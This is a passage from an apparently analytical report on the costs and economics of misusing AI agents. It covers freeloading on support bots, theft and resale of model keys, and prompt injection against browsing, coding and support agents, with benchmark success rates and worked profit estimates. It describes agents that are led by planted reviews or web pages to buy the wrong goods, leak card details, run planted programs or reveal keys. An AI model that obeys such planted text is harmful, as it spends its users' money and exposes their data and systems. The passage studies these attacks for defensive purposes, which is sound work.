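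The shortage also has a simple explanation, which is that free assistants are better than support bots for casual questions. Justin St-Maurice, an adviser at Info-Tech Research Group, asked CIO why anyone would bother with a company's chatbot when ChatGPT has free accounts. Kale replied that free assistants soon limit heavy users, while support bots have no such limits and run more capable models. He is right that limits matter. Hou and colleagues found code for choosing or switching between accounts on 304 paths, often to let a project use several free allowances. But Vercel's documentation chat ran on a small model, so his description doesn't fit every support bot. Freeloaders appear to prefer managing several accounts on a good assistant to using a support bot.

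### What the terms prohibit

Hou and colleagues also read the terms of service they could obtain, which covered 62 services. Of these, 58 explicitly prohibit at least one of five practices that freeloading projects may rely on. The numbers below also include terms that restrict a practice only in some circumstances, such as a ban on commercial resale that doesn't cover free sharing.

| Practice | Services that restrict it, out of 62 |
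|---|---|
| Automated access, such as scripts that send prompts | 57 |
| Offering the service to others through a relay | 50 |
| Getting round usage limits | 49 |
| Sharing an account | 48 |
| Using several accounts or claiming free allowances repeatedly | 35 |

Whether a project breaks a service's rules depends on how the project works, so this doesn't mean that 58 services prohibit every adapter, or that nearly all 513 projects break the rules. One project that the researchers traced uses ChatGPT without logging in, so a ban on sharing accounts doesn't apply to it. OpenAI's ban on extracting output programmatically does apply, because the project has to read the answer off the web service to pass it on. Twelve services don't mention relays in their terms, but 11 of them prohibit something else on the list.

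A ban in the terms of service gives the operator grounds to close an account, but that does little to stop someone who has no account or can open another.

### What freeloaders add to the bill

Kale told CIO that an ordinary support query uses 200 to 300 tokens, while a request for code uses more than 2,000. He called this a roughly tenfold difference in cost per session, which is right for a 200-token query but closer to sevenfold for a 300-token one.

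Suppose that 5% of sessions come from freeloaders and cost ten times as much as the rest. If an ordinary session costs one unit, 100 sessions cost 145 units, which is 45% more than 100 ordinary sessions would cost. If the freeloaders come on top of the usual customers, the operator pays 145 units where it would have paid 95, an increase of 53%.

Kale's figures seem to leave out the hidden instructions and tool descriptions, which accounted for most of the garden shop's costs in the earlier example. If a token the model writes costs five times as much as one it reads, a common ratio, then a visitor who asks for 2,000 tokens of code in a single message costs the shop less than twice as much as an ordinary customer. This is because the model reads the instructions only once and doesn't use a tool.

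A coding program connected through an adapter is far more expensive. In one session, it might make 50 requests, each requiring the model to read 20,000 tokens of the user's code and write 1,000 tokens.

| Freeloader's session | Cost compared with an ordinary session | Rise in the bill if 5% of sessions are like this |
|---|---|---|
| One coding question, against Kale's 300-token query | 6.7 times | 28% |
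| One coding question, against Kale's 200-token query | 10 times | 45% |
| One coding question to the garden shop | 1.8 times | 4% |
| Coding program connected to the garden shop | about 200 times | about 980% |

The shop can therefore mostly ignore visitors who type in a coding question for fun. If an ordinary session costs half a cent and the shop has 10,000 sessions a month, its bill is $50, and even a 45% rise would add only $22.50. But a session with the coding program would cost about a dollar, so one keen developer could double the bill by running 50 of them in a month. A limit on message length would prevent this particular case without affecting many customers, since few need to send 20,000 tokens.

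Nobody quoted by CIO had measured what share of sessions come from freeloaders. Kale's 5% is a hypothetical, and so is the 5 to 8% that Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research says could consume a quarter or more of the total cost. Gogia's cost estimate isn't separate evidence, because it follows from multiplying that share by seven to ten times the usual cost per session. The surge at Vercel was hard to overlook, but both men argue that operators could miss this problem because it would appear as a slow rise in cost per session.

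Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner doubts that freeloading will do large organisations much harm, because most pay a flat rate for model use or run their own models. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026) suggests that operators may do best to ignore it. That is reasonable for a bot that only gets the odd coding question, but companies that sell AI products can lose a lot of money. In *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder*, Vo (2026) says fraud cost her tens of thousands of dollars in a year at ChatPRD, her AI service for product managers. People farmed its free trials, resold promotional codes and put relays in front of the product. She eventually ended free trials for everyone, including honest customers.

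## The market in stolen model access

A freeloader can only use what a product offers. In LLMjacking, the attacker bypasses the agent, so better instructions for the agent can't stop him. With a key stolen from the garden shop, he could pick a more expensive model than the shop's chat uses, if the account allows it.

Some thieves don't need a key. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) explains that many organisations run models on their own machines with Ollama, a program that doesn't require a password. Anyone can use the model on such a machine if it is reachable from the internet. The owner gets no bill from a model provider, but pays for the electricity and loses processing time.

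An attacker can also persuade an agent to reveal its key, then use the models without the agent. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, describes how one of its researchers ran agents through a web app that should have required a Google login. A flaw turned the login off and left the app open to the internet for several days in March 2026. An attacker found the app, prompted an agent to reveal its key, and used the key for three weeks. Zeng and colleagues found, however, that it is usually easier to persuade an agent to use a key than to reveal one.

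### How stolen access reaches a buyer

Sysdig, the cloud-security company where Clark directs threat research, coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024. The attackers it was watching had a script that could check stolen credentials against ten AI services. According to Sysdig, these checks determined only what each credential could do and how much use it allowed, without running any real queries.

By the winter of 2025–26, this kind of checking was part of a larger business. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes three stages observed between December and January. Scanners searched the internet for open model servers and MCP servers. Two to eight hours later, on average, computers associated with a site called silver.inc tested these servers by trying placeholder keys, listing the available models and judging the quality of the answers. The site then sold access to more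 than 30 model providers at 40 to 60% below list price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and took PayPal and cryptocurrency.

Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. Their evidence that one person ran the site is fairly direct, since its administration page displayed a greeting with the alias "Hecker" and the site shared infrastructure with another service they attribute to him. They link the scanners to the site mainly by timing, and they acknowledge that silver.inc may have read scan results that other people published. They also don't trace answers from any particular server to a paying customer. Open Ollama servers can't provide GPT or Claude, so silver.inc must have had other sources for those models, such as stolen keys or open gateways to companies' paid accounts.

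silver.inc's advertised discount fits the earlier argument that list price limits what stolen inference can sell for, but its price is far above the 5 to 10% of list in Vercel's example. A victim paying list price loses between $1.67 and $2.50 for each dollar silver.inc takes in, compared with $10 to $20 in Vercel's estimate. Buyers may well pay more for a choice of many models than for answers from a documentation chat. Neither source reports how much anyone sold.

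Court proceedings provide an earlier account of the trade. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over misuse of its AI services, and two months later it named four of the network's members. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the network Storm-2139 and divides it into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users. A company lawyer told The Hacker News (2025) that the members had collected Microsoft customers' credentials from public sources. Microsoft also got a court order to seize a website that seemed to be central to the operation, according to Masterhacks' *Microsoft expone a los hackers de LLMjacking detrás del esquema de abuso*. These are Microsoft's allegations as plaintiff, and the seizure order was not a final ruling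 on them.

TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes* reports that the users allegedly wanted explicit deepfakes of celebrities. The network's tools bypassed the safeguards that would have blocked those images. Microsoft doesn't sell that service, so its list price didn't limit what these customers would pay.

The market may extend to models that nobody can buy yet. METR holds keys to some unreleased models and to some models without their usual safeguards. In May 2026, attackers persistently probed its public systems and tried to phish its staff. METR had received a tip that the attackers seemed to be after money and might want access to frontier models. It found no sign that they got any non-public data.

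### What decoy servers can count

Pillar recorded 35,000 attack sessions from the campaign on honeypots, which are decoy servers that look open and unprotected. The average was 972 sessions a day, which implies about 36 days of recording. Ordinary customers have no reason to visit a decoy, so almost everyone who does is searching for open servers. Decoys also record what visitors send, so they are good evidence of how attackers work and how quickly they arrive. Cohen and Fogel say attempts begin within hours of a server appearing in a public search engine for internet-connected machines.

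Decoys are much worse at showing how many attackers there are. The 35,000 sessions can't all be attributed to silver.inc, because by late January 60% of the traffic in Pillar's investigation came from a separate campaign. Its operators were looking for MCP servers, apparently as a way into companies' internal systems.

A couple of busy machines can also produce a large number of sessions. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* quotes the security company GreyNoise, which saw two internet addresses generate 80,469 sessions in eleven days from December 28, 2025. Enterprise Security Tech's *Attackers Are Quietly Mapping the AI Stack* reports more than 91,000 sessions on an Ollama decoy between October 2025 and January 2026. The two figures probably come from the same decoy. If so, the two addresses produced nearly 90% of the sessions.

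A session on a decoy also doesn't mean that anyone has lost anything. Some visitors are researchers conducting surveys, and others check a server once and never return. A decoy can't show how many real servers the same visitors found, or how much they earned from those servers.

Counts of open servers have a different weakness, which is that they show only how many servers attackers could abuse. Clark cites independent researchers who found about 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet in more than 130 countries. That total presumably includes many small machines with weak models and some decoys, and nobody has measured what share of the servers attackers use.

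### What victims have lost

Firms that sell protection provide most of the evidence on attackers' methods, but the figures for actual losses come mainly from victims. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports on a small development company in Mexico that normally spent $180 a month on AI. METR estimated the value of the model credits its attacker used. Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026) collects charges that individual users reported after a breach at a coding-tool company. The table compares these losses with Sysdig's much older estimate.

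| Case | Loss | Average per day | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig's worst case, May 2024 | Modelled, not observed | Up to $46,000 | Clark, whose company sells protection |
| Mexican developers, February 2026 | $82,314 in about two days | About $41,000 | The victims, in Tech Newsday |
| METR, March 2026 | About $600,000 over three weeks | About $29,000 | The victim, METR |
| Individual OpenCode users, October 2026 | Up to $1,700 each | Not reported | The victims, in Infobae |

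The two large losses show that Sysdig's estimate was realistic for a very bad day. They are weak evidence of what a typical theft costs, because a company that loses $50 has no reason to tell the press.

The person whose key is stolen doesn't always pay. A model developer had given METR its credits for free, so METR lost no money and the developer supplied three weeks of inference to a thief. At silver.inc's prices, $600,000 worth of use would have sold for $240,000 to $360,000, although METR doesn't report that the thief sold any of it. OpenAI said it was refunding the credits that attackers used in the OpenCode breach. By early March, the Mexican company had asked Google for relief but not received any.

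METR doesn't sell security products, and it was unusually frank about why nobody noticed for so long. Its staff were used to running huge evaluations and seeing strange errors, so heavy use didn't stand out. Not all users of its usage dashboard could see the requests the provider had rejected for exceeding rate limits. METR's credits were also free, so nothing naturally capped spending, and at the time METR couldn't set a limit on that kind of key.

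A company can be a victim even if it has never used the models itself. In a case from May 2026, an attacker had a long-term access key to a company's cloud account and tried to use the AI models that the cloud provider offered. One of the errors he got was for a missing form in which customers have to explain what they want the models for. He used the account's permissions to give himself administrator access, and then appears to have filled in the form.

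CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* recorded nearly 200,000 requests in the two minutes that followed, more than 75 times the peak rate at Vercel's chat. The cloud provider's rate limits then cut the traffic to a trickle. Most of the requests varied in length and used a wide range of models, so CrowdStrike thinks they came from a reseller's customers. Others were tiny messages sent mainly to one large model, apparently to check that the service was still working.

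Shivam points out in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that CrowdStrike, which also sells protection, calls the impact significant but doesn't give the final bill. The number of requests is a poor guide to the bill because many were rejected as invalid, and providers don't normally charge for those.

### The OpenCode breach

OpenCode is the free coding program that Dezendorf copied for his Chipotle project. Its maker also runs OpenCode Console, a paid online service where users can store their keys for other companies' models. On the night of October 16, 2026, an attacker got into a system that OpenCode was retiring and accessed keys belonging to 1.4% of Console users. People who only used the program on their own computers were safe, because it doesn't send their keys to the company.

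Several users found out from their spending alerts before OpenCode emailed them. One reported charges of $281 from OpenAI and $168 from Anthropic, and another reported more than $700 from OpenAI before he disconnected his key. Anthropic cancelled the keys it believed the attacker had, and Google suspended projects that showed signs of misuse. OpenCode hasn't said how many people 1.4% represents, so the total loss is unknown.

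OpenCode said the breach was related to "a large-scale distillation attack". Distillation means training a cheaper model on the answers of a more expensive one, in this case without permission. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, explains why this is plausible. Distillation needs a great many answers, and people in countries with restricted access to American models could use stolen keys to get them.

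But sceptics replied that this looked like ordinary key theft and that nobody had shown what the attacker did with the answers. One of them, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, objected to stretching the word to cover stolen keys, and said it was unclear why the volume was so high or what it had to do with training a model. His post appears in Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari*.

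The sceptics have the better case for now. Distillation would produce heavy use, but so would resale, which is how CrowdStrike explains the traffic it saw in May. The content of the requests might settle the question, since someone training a model would probably send large batches of similar questions, while a reseller's customers would ask about many different subjects. OpenCode hasn't published any evidence about what the requests contained.

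A service that stores keys for many customers is an efficient target because one break-in gives access to accounts with several providers. On October 21, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a program that companies use as a gateway to many models. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* traces the attack to a key the project leaked in May and failed to cancel. The malicious version was downloaded about 49,000 times, which isn't a count of victims, and it collected passwords and keys from the computers it ran on. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

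### Using stolen models to attack others

The CrowdStrike case suggests that resale continued in 2026, and two security companies also found people running attack software on other people's models. On June 12, someone connected a program to an open Ollama server that Sysdig could observe. The program sent its full instructions with every request, so Clark's team could read how it worked. The program used the model to identify the software on a target, match it to known weaknesses, write exploits for them, and decide what to do after breaking in. The developer added and rewrote parts of it over eight and a half hours, then returned two days later with the improved version.

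Every target was on a private practice network, and some were fictitious applications that the developer had apparently set up himself. Clark writes that the developer's intention is "still unclear" and that the tool could have legitimate uses, although taking someone else's computing power is illegal either way. Sysdig saw the developer use someone else's model to build an attack tool, but didn't see him attack anyone. Clark's claim that stolen computing is pushing the cost of such tools towards zero goes well beyond this one case.

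The program also requested three commercial models, including GPT-4o mini, which an Ollama server can't provide. Clark concludes that the developer wrote it for paid services and then switched to a free server. GPT-4o mini is very cheap, so he may not have saved much money. Anonymity could have been just as attractive, since people can use an open server without identifying themselves.

Symantec, another security company, captured something closer to a working attack. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that in the summer of 2026, the operators of an attack agent sent their full instructions to a Symantec decoy, believing a real model would carry them out. They instructed the model to find new targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, continuing for up to 100,000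 steps without asking a person for approval. Their request described about 74 tools for this work, including some that scanned the internet for further targets.

A day later, the decoy received a request from another address for its model to decode some text. The text was a script that installs mining software, and it seemed to be meant for servers that handle video from smart cameras. The decoy recorded both requests and ran neither, so Symantec knows what the operators wanted the agent to do but didn't see the agent break into anything. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests over the monitoring period, but most came from people looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings files.

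Symantec gives three reasons for using a stranger's model: the stranger pays, the attacker stays anonymous, and no provider can ban his account. The savings matter more here than for the scam emails that Kang and colleagues priced, where free inference saved less than two cents per email. At half a cent per request, which is what Vercel's chat cost, 100,000 steps would cost about $500, and requests that include 74 tool descriptions would probably cost more. An attacker who paid for the model would have to earn that money back from machines such as camera servers, which are unlikely to mine much cryptocurrency. If the model is free, he can afford to attack them even if most attempts earn nothing.

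## Browsing and coding agents redirected by what they read

Unlike a stolen key, planted text can let an outsider use whatever a user has given an agent access to, such as a mailbox, a shopping account or a computer. Researchers have used it against web-browsing and coding agents, with success rates from 0 to 100%. Whether a criminal could make money this way depends at least as much on how many agents read the text, and what the criminal can get from each one, as on the success rate.

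### One attack from start to finish

Suppose a man asks his browsing agent to buy a well-reviewed garden hose for under £40 from an online marketplace. The agent can use his account there, which holds his address and card details. It searches for hoses, opens a listing and reads the reviews. The seller of a rival hose wrote one of those reviews and included text that steers agents to his own product.

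If the model follows this text, it outputs a request to open the rival listing, and the agent buys that hose with the customer's card. The agent then reports that it has bought a well-reviewed hose for £35, and the customer may never notice anything wrong.

Any of these steps can fail, and the rival seller earns nothing unless they all work.

| Step | How it can fail | Effect on the seller's profit |
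|---|---|---|
| The seller posts the review | The marketplace rejects or deletes it | Raises c, because he has to post again |
| The agent reads it | The agent chooses another listing or skips the reviews | Lowers p |
| The model changes its plan | The model ignores the text or warns the customer | Lowers p |
| The agent buys the rival hose | The customer has to approve the purchase and refuses | Lowers p |
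| The seller keeps the money | The customer returns the hose, or the marketplace withholds payment | Lowers p |

Here v is the seller's profit on one hose, and c is what he pays for each review. The success rate in a laboratory is usually higher than p, because laboratory tests leave out several of these steps.

### Early tests on commercial agents

In February 2025, Li and colleagues published attacks on two commercial browsing agents, Anthropic's Computer Use and MultiOn. An agent given an ordinary shopping request would find a Reddit post by the researchers, follow its link to their website and carry out the instructions there. The researchers invented a refrigerator for the agents to look up so that real shoppers wouldn't come across the posts.

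Once Computer Use had reached the Reddit post, it gave a credit card number and address to the fake shop in 10 of 10 trials. It also downloaded and ran an unknown program from a deliberately suspicious site in 10 of 10 trials, and sent all ten phishing emails the researchers requested. But when the researchers gave it the link to the fake shop directly, the attack failed in all ten trials, so the agent seems to have treated the site as safe because Reddit led to it. Some of the same attacks worked on MultiOn, but its owner withdrew the product before the researchers could measure how often they succeeded.

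Li and colleagues also attacked two research tools for chemists. PaperQA picked their planted document out of a database of more than 10,000 in all 100 trials, and ChemCrow returned a recipe for nerve gas to a user who had asked how to make a medicine.

The researchers say that none of this required knowledge of machine learning, and their plainest Reddit posts worked best. An attacker would still have to build a convincing website, register its address and get it into search results. The trials also began with the agent already at the post, so the perfect scores leave out the difficult step of getting it there. Anthropic has since replaced the model several times and added safeguards, so the scores are out of date.

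Better scores on known attacks can be misleading, though, as CAISI showed in January 2025. It tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks better than most models. The test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks from ETH Zurich. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the office tasks and tried them on the rest. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked on the travel, chat and banking tasks without being adapted.

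Repetition also raised the success rate. When CAISI tried to get the agent to do five harmful things, the average rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. The agent must have kept resisting in some cases, because 25 independent attempts with a 57% chance each would almost certainly have produced a success. It often ran a malicious program for the attacker, but it rarely completed a long sequence of stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. An attacker who only needs a program to run would therefore succeed more often than the average.

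### Shopping agents and who is harmed

A planted review can harm people other than the agent's user. Wang, Li and colleagues measured this in a simulated online marketplace in *Who Pays the Price?* (2026). They tested two browsing agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacker could change only what a real reviewer or seller can, such as reviews, ratings and product details.

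The benchmark has 264 cases, and the researchers ran each one three times on all four combinations of agent and model, for 3,168 runs in total. The attack was in the marketplace's content in 156 cases and, for comparison, directly in the user's request in the other 108. Text planted in the marketplace succeeded in 42 to 69% of runs, depending on the combination.

| Target of the planted text | Example | Attack succeeded | User's own task disrupted |
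|---|---|---|---|
| User | The agent buys the attacker's product or publishes the user's address | 50% | 19% |
| Seller | The agent cancels an order or posts a bad rating | 57–60% | 35–39% |
| Platform | The agent obeys a fake notice in the marketplace's name | 46–48% | 35% |

The platform figures mostly cover the same runs as the user and seller figures, because an agent that obeys a fake notice usually harms a user or a seller too. Attacks on users disrupted the task least often, so a user who checks only that something arrived could easily miss them.

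The averages don't show how much the results varied by goal. With GPT-5, both agents bought the attacker's preferred product in 83 to 100% of runs but never published the user's personal details in 72 runs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they published those details in 28 to 44% of runs. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents don't reliably resist any of the goals. That is true of the four combinations of agent and model taken together, but not of the agents using GPT-5 when the goal was to publish personal details.

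The attack also worked better the closer the attacker's product was to what the user wanted. The agents bought the attacker's product in 71 to 79% of runs when it belonged to the same category as the user's, and in about 30% when it did not. This limits the attacker's gains, because p tends to be highest where v is low. For example, a seller can divert the sale of a hose fairly easily, but earns only the profit on that hose.

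Some of these successful attacks also resemble ordinary fake reviews. In some cases, the user had told the agent to buy a different product if the reviews recommended one, so an agent that believed a false review was following its instructions, as a human shopper might.

The study cost about $850 in model fees, including failed runs, tests without attacks and automated judging. That is at most 27 cents per attacked run. In a real attack, the victim or his agent's operator pays for the agent, so this figure isn't the attacker's cost. But an attacker who wanted to rehearse would have similar expenses, which belong in F.

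### Coding agents

A coding agent can do more damage than a shopping agent because it runs programs, often on a computer that holds passwords and keys. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* showed how easily a user's request can trigger an attack. Two researchers at the institute, a policy research group, planted misleading files in a copy of a free code library, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to test the library's security. Both agents ran the researchers' program on the machine they were working on.

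Both agents were running in a mode where an automated check, rather than the user, approves most commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* lists three Claude models and GPT-5.5 among those affected. The researchers designed the attack for Claude Code, and it worked on Codex without changes. This was a demonstration, so it doesn't establish how often such an attack would succeed.

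The AI Now Institute recommends against using any agent that reads untrusted material and can also run code or reach sensitive systems. That would rule out most coding agents as people use them now.

In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a more gradual attack. They built websites with instructions for business tasks such as settling travel expenses. Each site first gives the agent five pieces of correct help, which it can check. The site then presents a harmful action, such as sending a signed letter to an outside address, as the next step, although the agent could finish the task without it.

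The researchers paired each of eight kinds of work with each of seven kinds of harm, making 56 cases, and counted an attack as successful if it worked in either of two attempts. The success rate was 85.7% on Codex with GPT-5.5, 67.9% on ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash and 60.7% on QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus, an average of 71.4%. Without the five pieces of help, the rate was 25.0% on Codex and 37.5% on ZCode.

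The attack succeeded in only 25.0% of cases when ZCode ran on the older GLM-5.1, so a newer model isn't automatically safer. The paper is less reliable on the kinds of harm because it contradicts itself, reporting that all three agents sent the signed letter every time and also that ZCode almost always resisted doing so.

The attacker needs to know each target's workflow, what its agent will search for and which features its software offers. This preparation makes F much higher than for a product review, but a signed letter or a copy of a company's data may be worth far more than the sale of a hose.

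Xu and colleagues also propose a defence, which is to tell the agent in its instructions that web content can't authorise sensitive actions, and to list who may do what. This stopped every attack on the two agents they tried, and the agents still completed all their tasks. However, they tested it only against their original attack, and CAISI's experience suggests it should also be tested against an attack written to defeat it.

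### Newer models and their scores

Anthropic published safety results for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. The company reports that the model's biggest improvements in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

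According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, which means about one in 35 succeeded.

For anyone building an agent, the choice of model matters a great deal. Gray Swan now publishes its own comparison of models from many developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind Google's. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

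The best scores show real progress since 2025, but they depend on which attacks the test includes. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, then wrote an attack specifically for Claude Code, and it succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of trials.

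OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score too well on the common tests for those tests to reveal much. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model to find new attacks.

### Why the rates can't be compared

The reported attack success rate for the same model can be 1.4% or 63%, depending on who measures it and how. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts at Claude Opus 4.5 in each of many browser scenarios. Individual attempts worked 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with the company's improved safeguards. Gray Swan used different attacks and measured how often at least one of 100 attempts worked, which was 63%.

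| System | What the test counted | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 in a browser, with safeguards | Each attack | 1.4% | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.5 | At least one success in 100 attempts | 63% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | At least one success in 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 4 Argon | At least one success in 15 attempts | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| BrowserUse with GPT-5 | Each run with planted text | 53.0% | Wang and colleagues |
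| Codex with GPT-5.5 | At least one success in two attempts, after five pieces of help | 85.7% | Xu and colleagues |

One also cannot convert the success rate for a single attempt into a rate for many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's success rate for a single strong attack as 4.7%. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. Evidently, some attacks failed almost every time while others succeeded quite often.

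How often an attack succeeds also depends on the kind of work the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts to redirect Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts.

Some developers test with a fixed list of known attacks, while others use an attacker that changes its approach when it fails. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, the share of known attacks it resisted, while 31.5% of adaptive attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded. VentureBeat warns against comparing the two results. The attacks on Opus 4.8 were harder, so the figures don't establish which model is safer.

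The agent's starting point can change the result. BrowserUse followed the instructions in a planted review in 97.2% of runs when Wang and colleagues started it at the review, but in 70.8% when it had to complete the whole shopping task. The difference seems to come from runs in which the agent never reached the review. A more capable agent would reach it more often, so attacks could succeed more often even if the agent were no more likely to follow the instructions once it read them.

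A score of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5 were a random sample of possible attacks, a true rate of about 2% could still produce no successes.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from researchers attacking agents they had set up themselves. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* records that Rehberger published such demonstrations almost daily in August 2025, against products including Codex, Cursor and Amp. The demonstrations prove that the products had weaknesses, but they weren't crimes, and nobody lost money.

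Lists of incidents can blur this distinction. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, describes a demonstration by researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN programme. Yet it refers to "direct harm to developers" from access that was only potential. Counting such entries as attacks will overstate how often criminals use planted text.

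There are real cases of planted text, however. In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a free tool for testing software, added an instruction telling coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. The maintainer apparently acted out of annoyance with people who leave their programming to AI, not for money. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not, according to the AI Now Institute. Criminals have attacked agents in other ways. The intruder at METR, for example, typed his request for a key directly to an agent.

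According to Cross, IBM put the average cost of a breach caused by prompt injection at $5.89 million. If the figure is right, IBM must have found some real breaches, but an average doesn't show how many there were or whether the attackers planted text for an agent to read.

### When a planted page pays

An attack with a low success rate can still be profitable if enough agents read the same page. Suppose it costs the hose seller $50 to get a review onto a popular listing, and he makes $5 on each sale he diverts. If 2% of the agents that read the review buy his hose and those sales stand, he needs 500 agents to read it to break even.

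| Agents that read the review | Diverted sales at 2% | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | −$40 |
| 500 | 10 | $0 |
| 10,000 | 200 | $950 |

Now suppose he puts the text on his own website, also for $50, and only one in 1,000 agents shopping for a hose finds it. Even if 10,000 agents go shopping, only ten read the page. At a success rate of 2%, he can expect to take in about $1. He would still lose $25 if half of the readers obeyed, so a more persuasive text wouldn't make the attack profitable.

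Xu and colleagues tested this step on the public web by publishing the helpful pages without the harmful request. ZCode found the right page in 46 of 56 tasks and used it in 43. The rate is high, but the researchers knew what the agent would look for, and the companies in the tasks were fictional, so few other pages probably competed with theirs. In the ten tasks where ZCode didn't find the page, other pages with similar titles ranked higher. An attacker can get his page found more easily if he chooses an obscure subject, but few agents will search for it. On a popular subject, he has to outrank established sites.

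The attacker can avoid this problem by putting text where agents already go. A change to a widely used code library reaches every agent that reviews the new version, and an email goes straight to the assistant that reads the mailbox. The author of a tool can likewise reach the agents that use it. Someone who repeatedly emails the same assistant gets many attempts at one victim, so the success rate within 15 or 100 attempts is a better measure of his chances. A planted page usually gets one attempt at each of many agents, so the success rate per attempt is more useful in that case.

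An attacker can also beat the average success rate by testing attacks on his own copy of the product first. If a model's 2% average means that one attack in 50 works nearly every time, he needs to find only that one, and it may work on every agent that uses the same model. Testing on the scale of Wang and colleagues' study would cost only hundreds of dollars in model fees, and Rehberger spent $500 testing a coding agent called Devin. But the developer can make the attack useless everywhere by changing the model, and the attacker then has to pay for another round of tests.

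## Support and healthcare agents asked directly to misuse their access

An attacker who can chat with an agent can ask for what he wants, see the answer at once and rephrase the request if the agent refuses. He doesn't have to plant text and wait for the agent to find it. Operators open support agents to anyone, and some of these agents can issue refunds, change records or reset passwords. Misusing these tools can harm other customers as well as the operator, while getting free answers from a support bot only adds to the operator's bill.

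### How a support agent decides

Suppose a customer of the garden shop asks for a £40 refund on a broken spade. The model looks up the order, compares the record and the customer's story with the refund policy in its hidden instructions, and either refuses or sends a request to the refund tool.

The shop can have the model apply its refund rules, or have the refund tool, which is ordinary software, apply them before it pays. If the tool rejects every amount over £50, nothing the customer tells the model can produce a £60 refund. If the limit is only in the model's instructions, the model reads it in the same text as the customer's arguments and may request £60 anyway.

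However, the tool can check only what the shop has on record.

| Rule | What the tool can check | What depends on the customer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Refund no more than £50 | The amount requested | Nothing |
| Refund only the customer's own orders | The logged-in account | Nothing |
| Refund only within 30 days of delivery | The delivery date | Nothing, unless he disputes the date |
| Refund goods that arrived broken | That the order exists and arrived | Whether the spade was broken |

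For the last rule, the shop has to ask for evidence, send the case to staff or accept some false claims, as shops with human staff already do. Even a rule in the tool can leave a gap. If the tool caps each request at £50, a customer can still ask for £50 five times, so the tool should also keep a running total.

### The Instagram takeovers

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to change the accounts' email addresses. Meta had launched the assistant in late 2025 to help people who were locked out, and by spring it could reset passwords.

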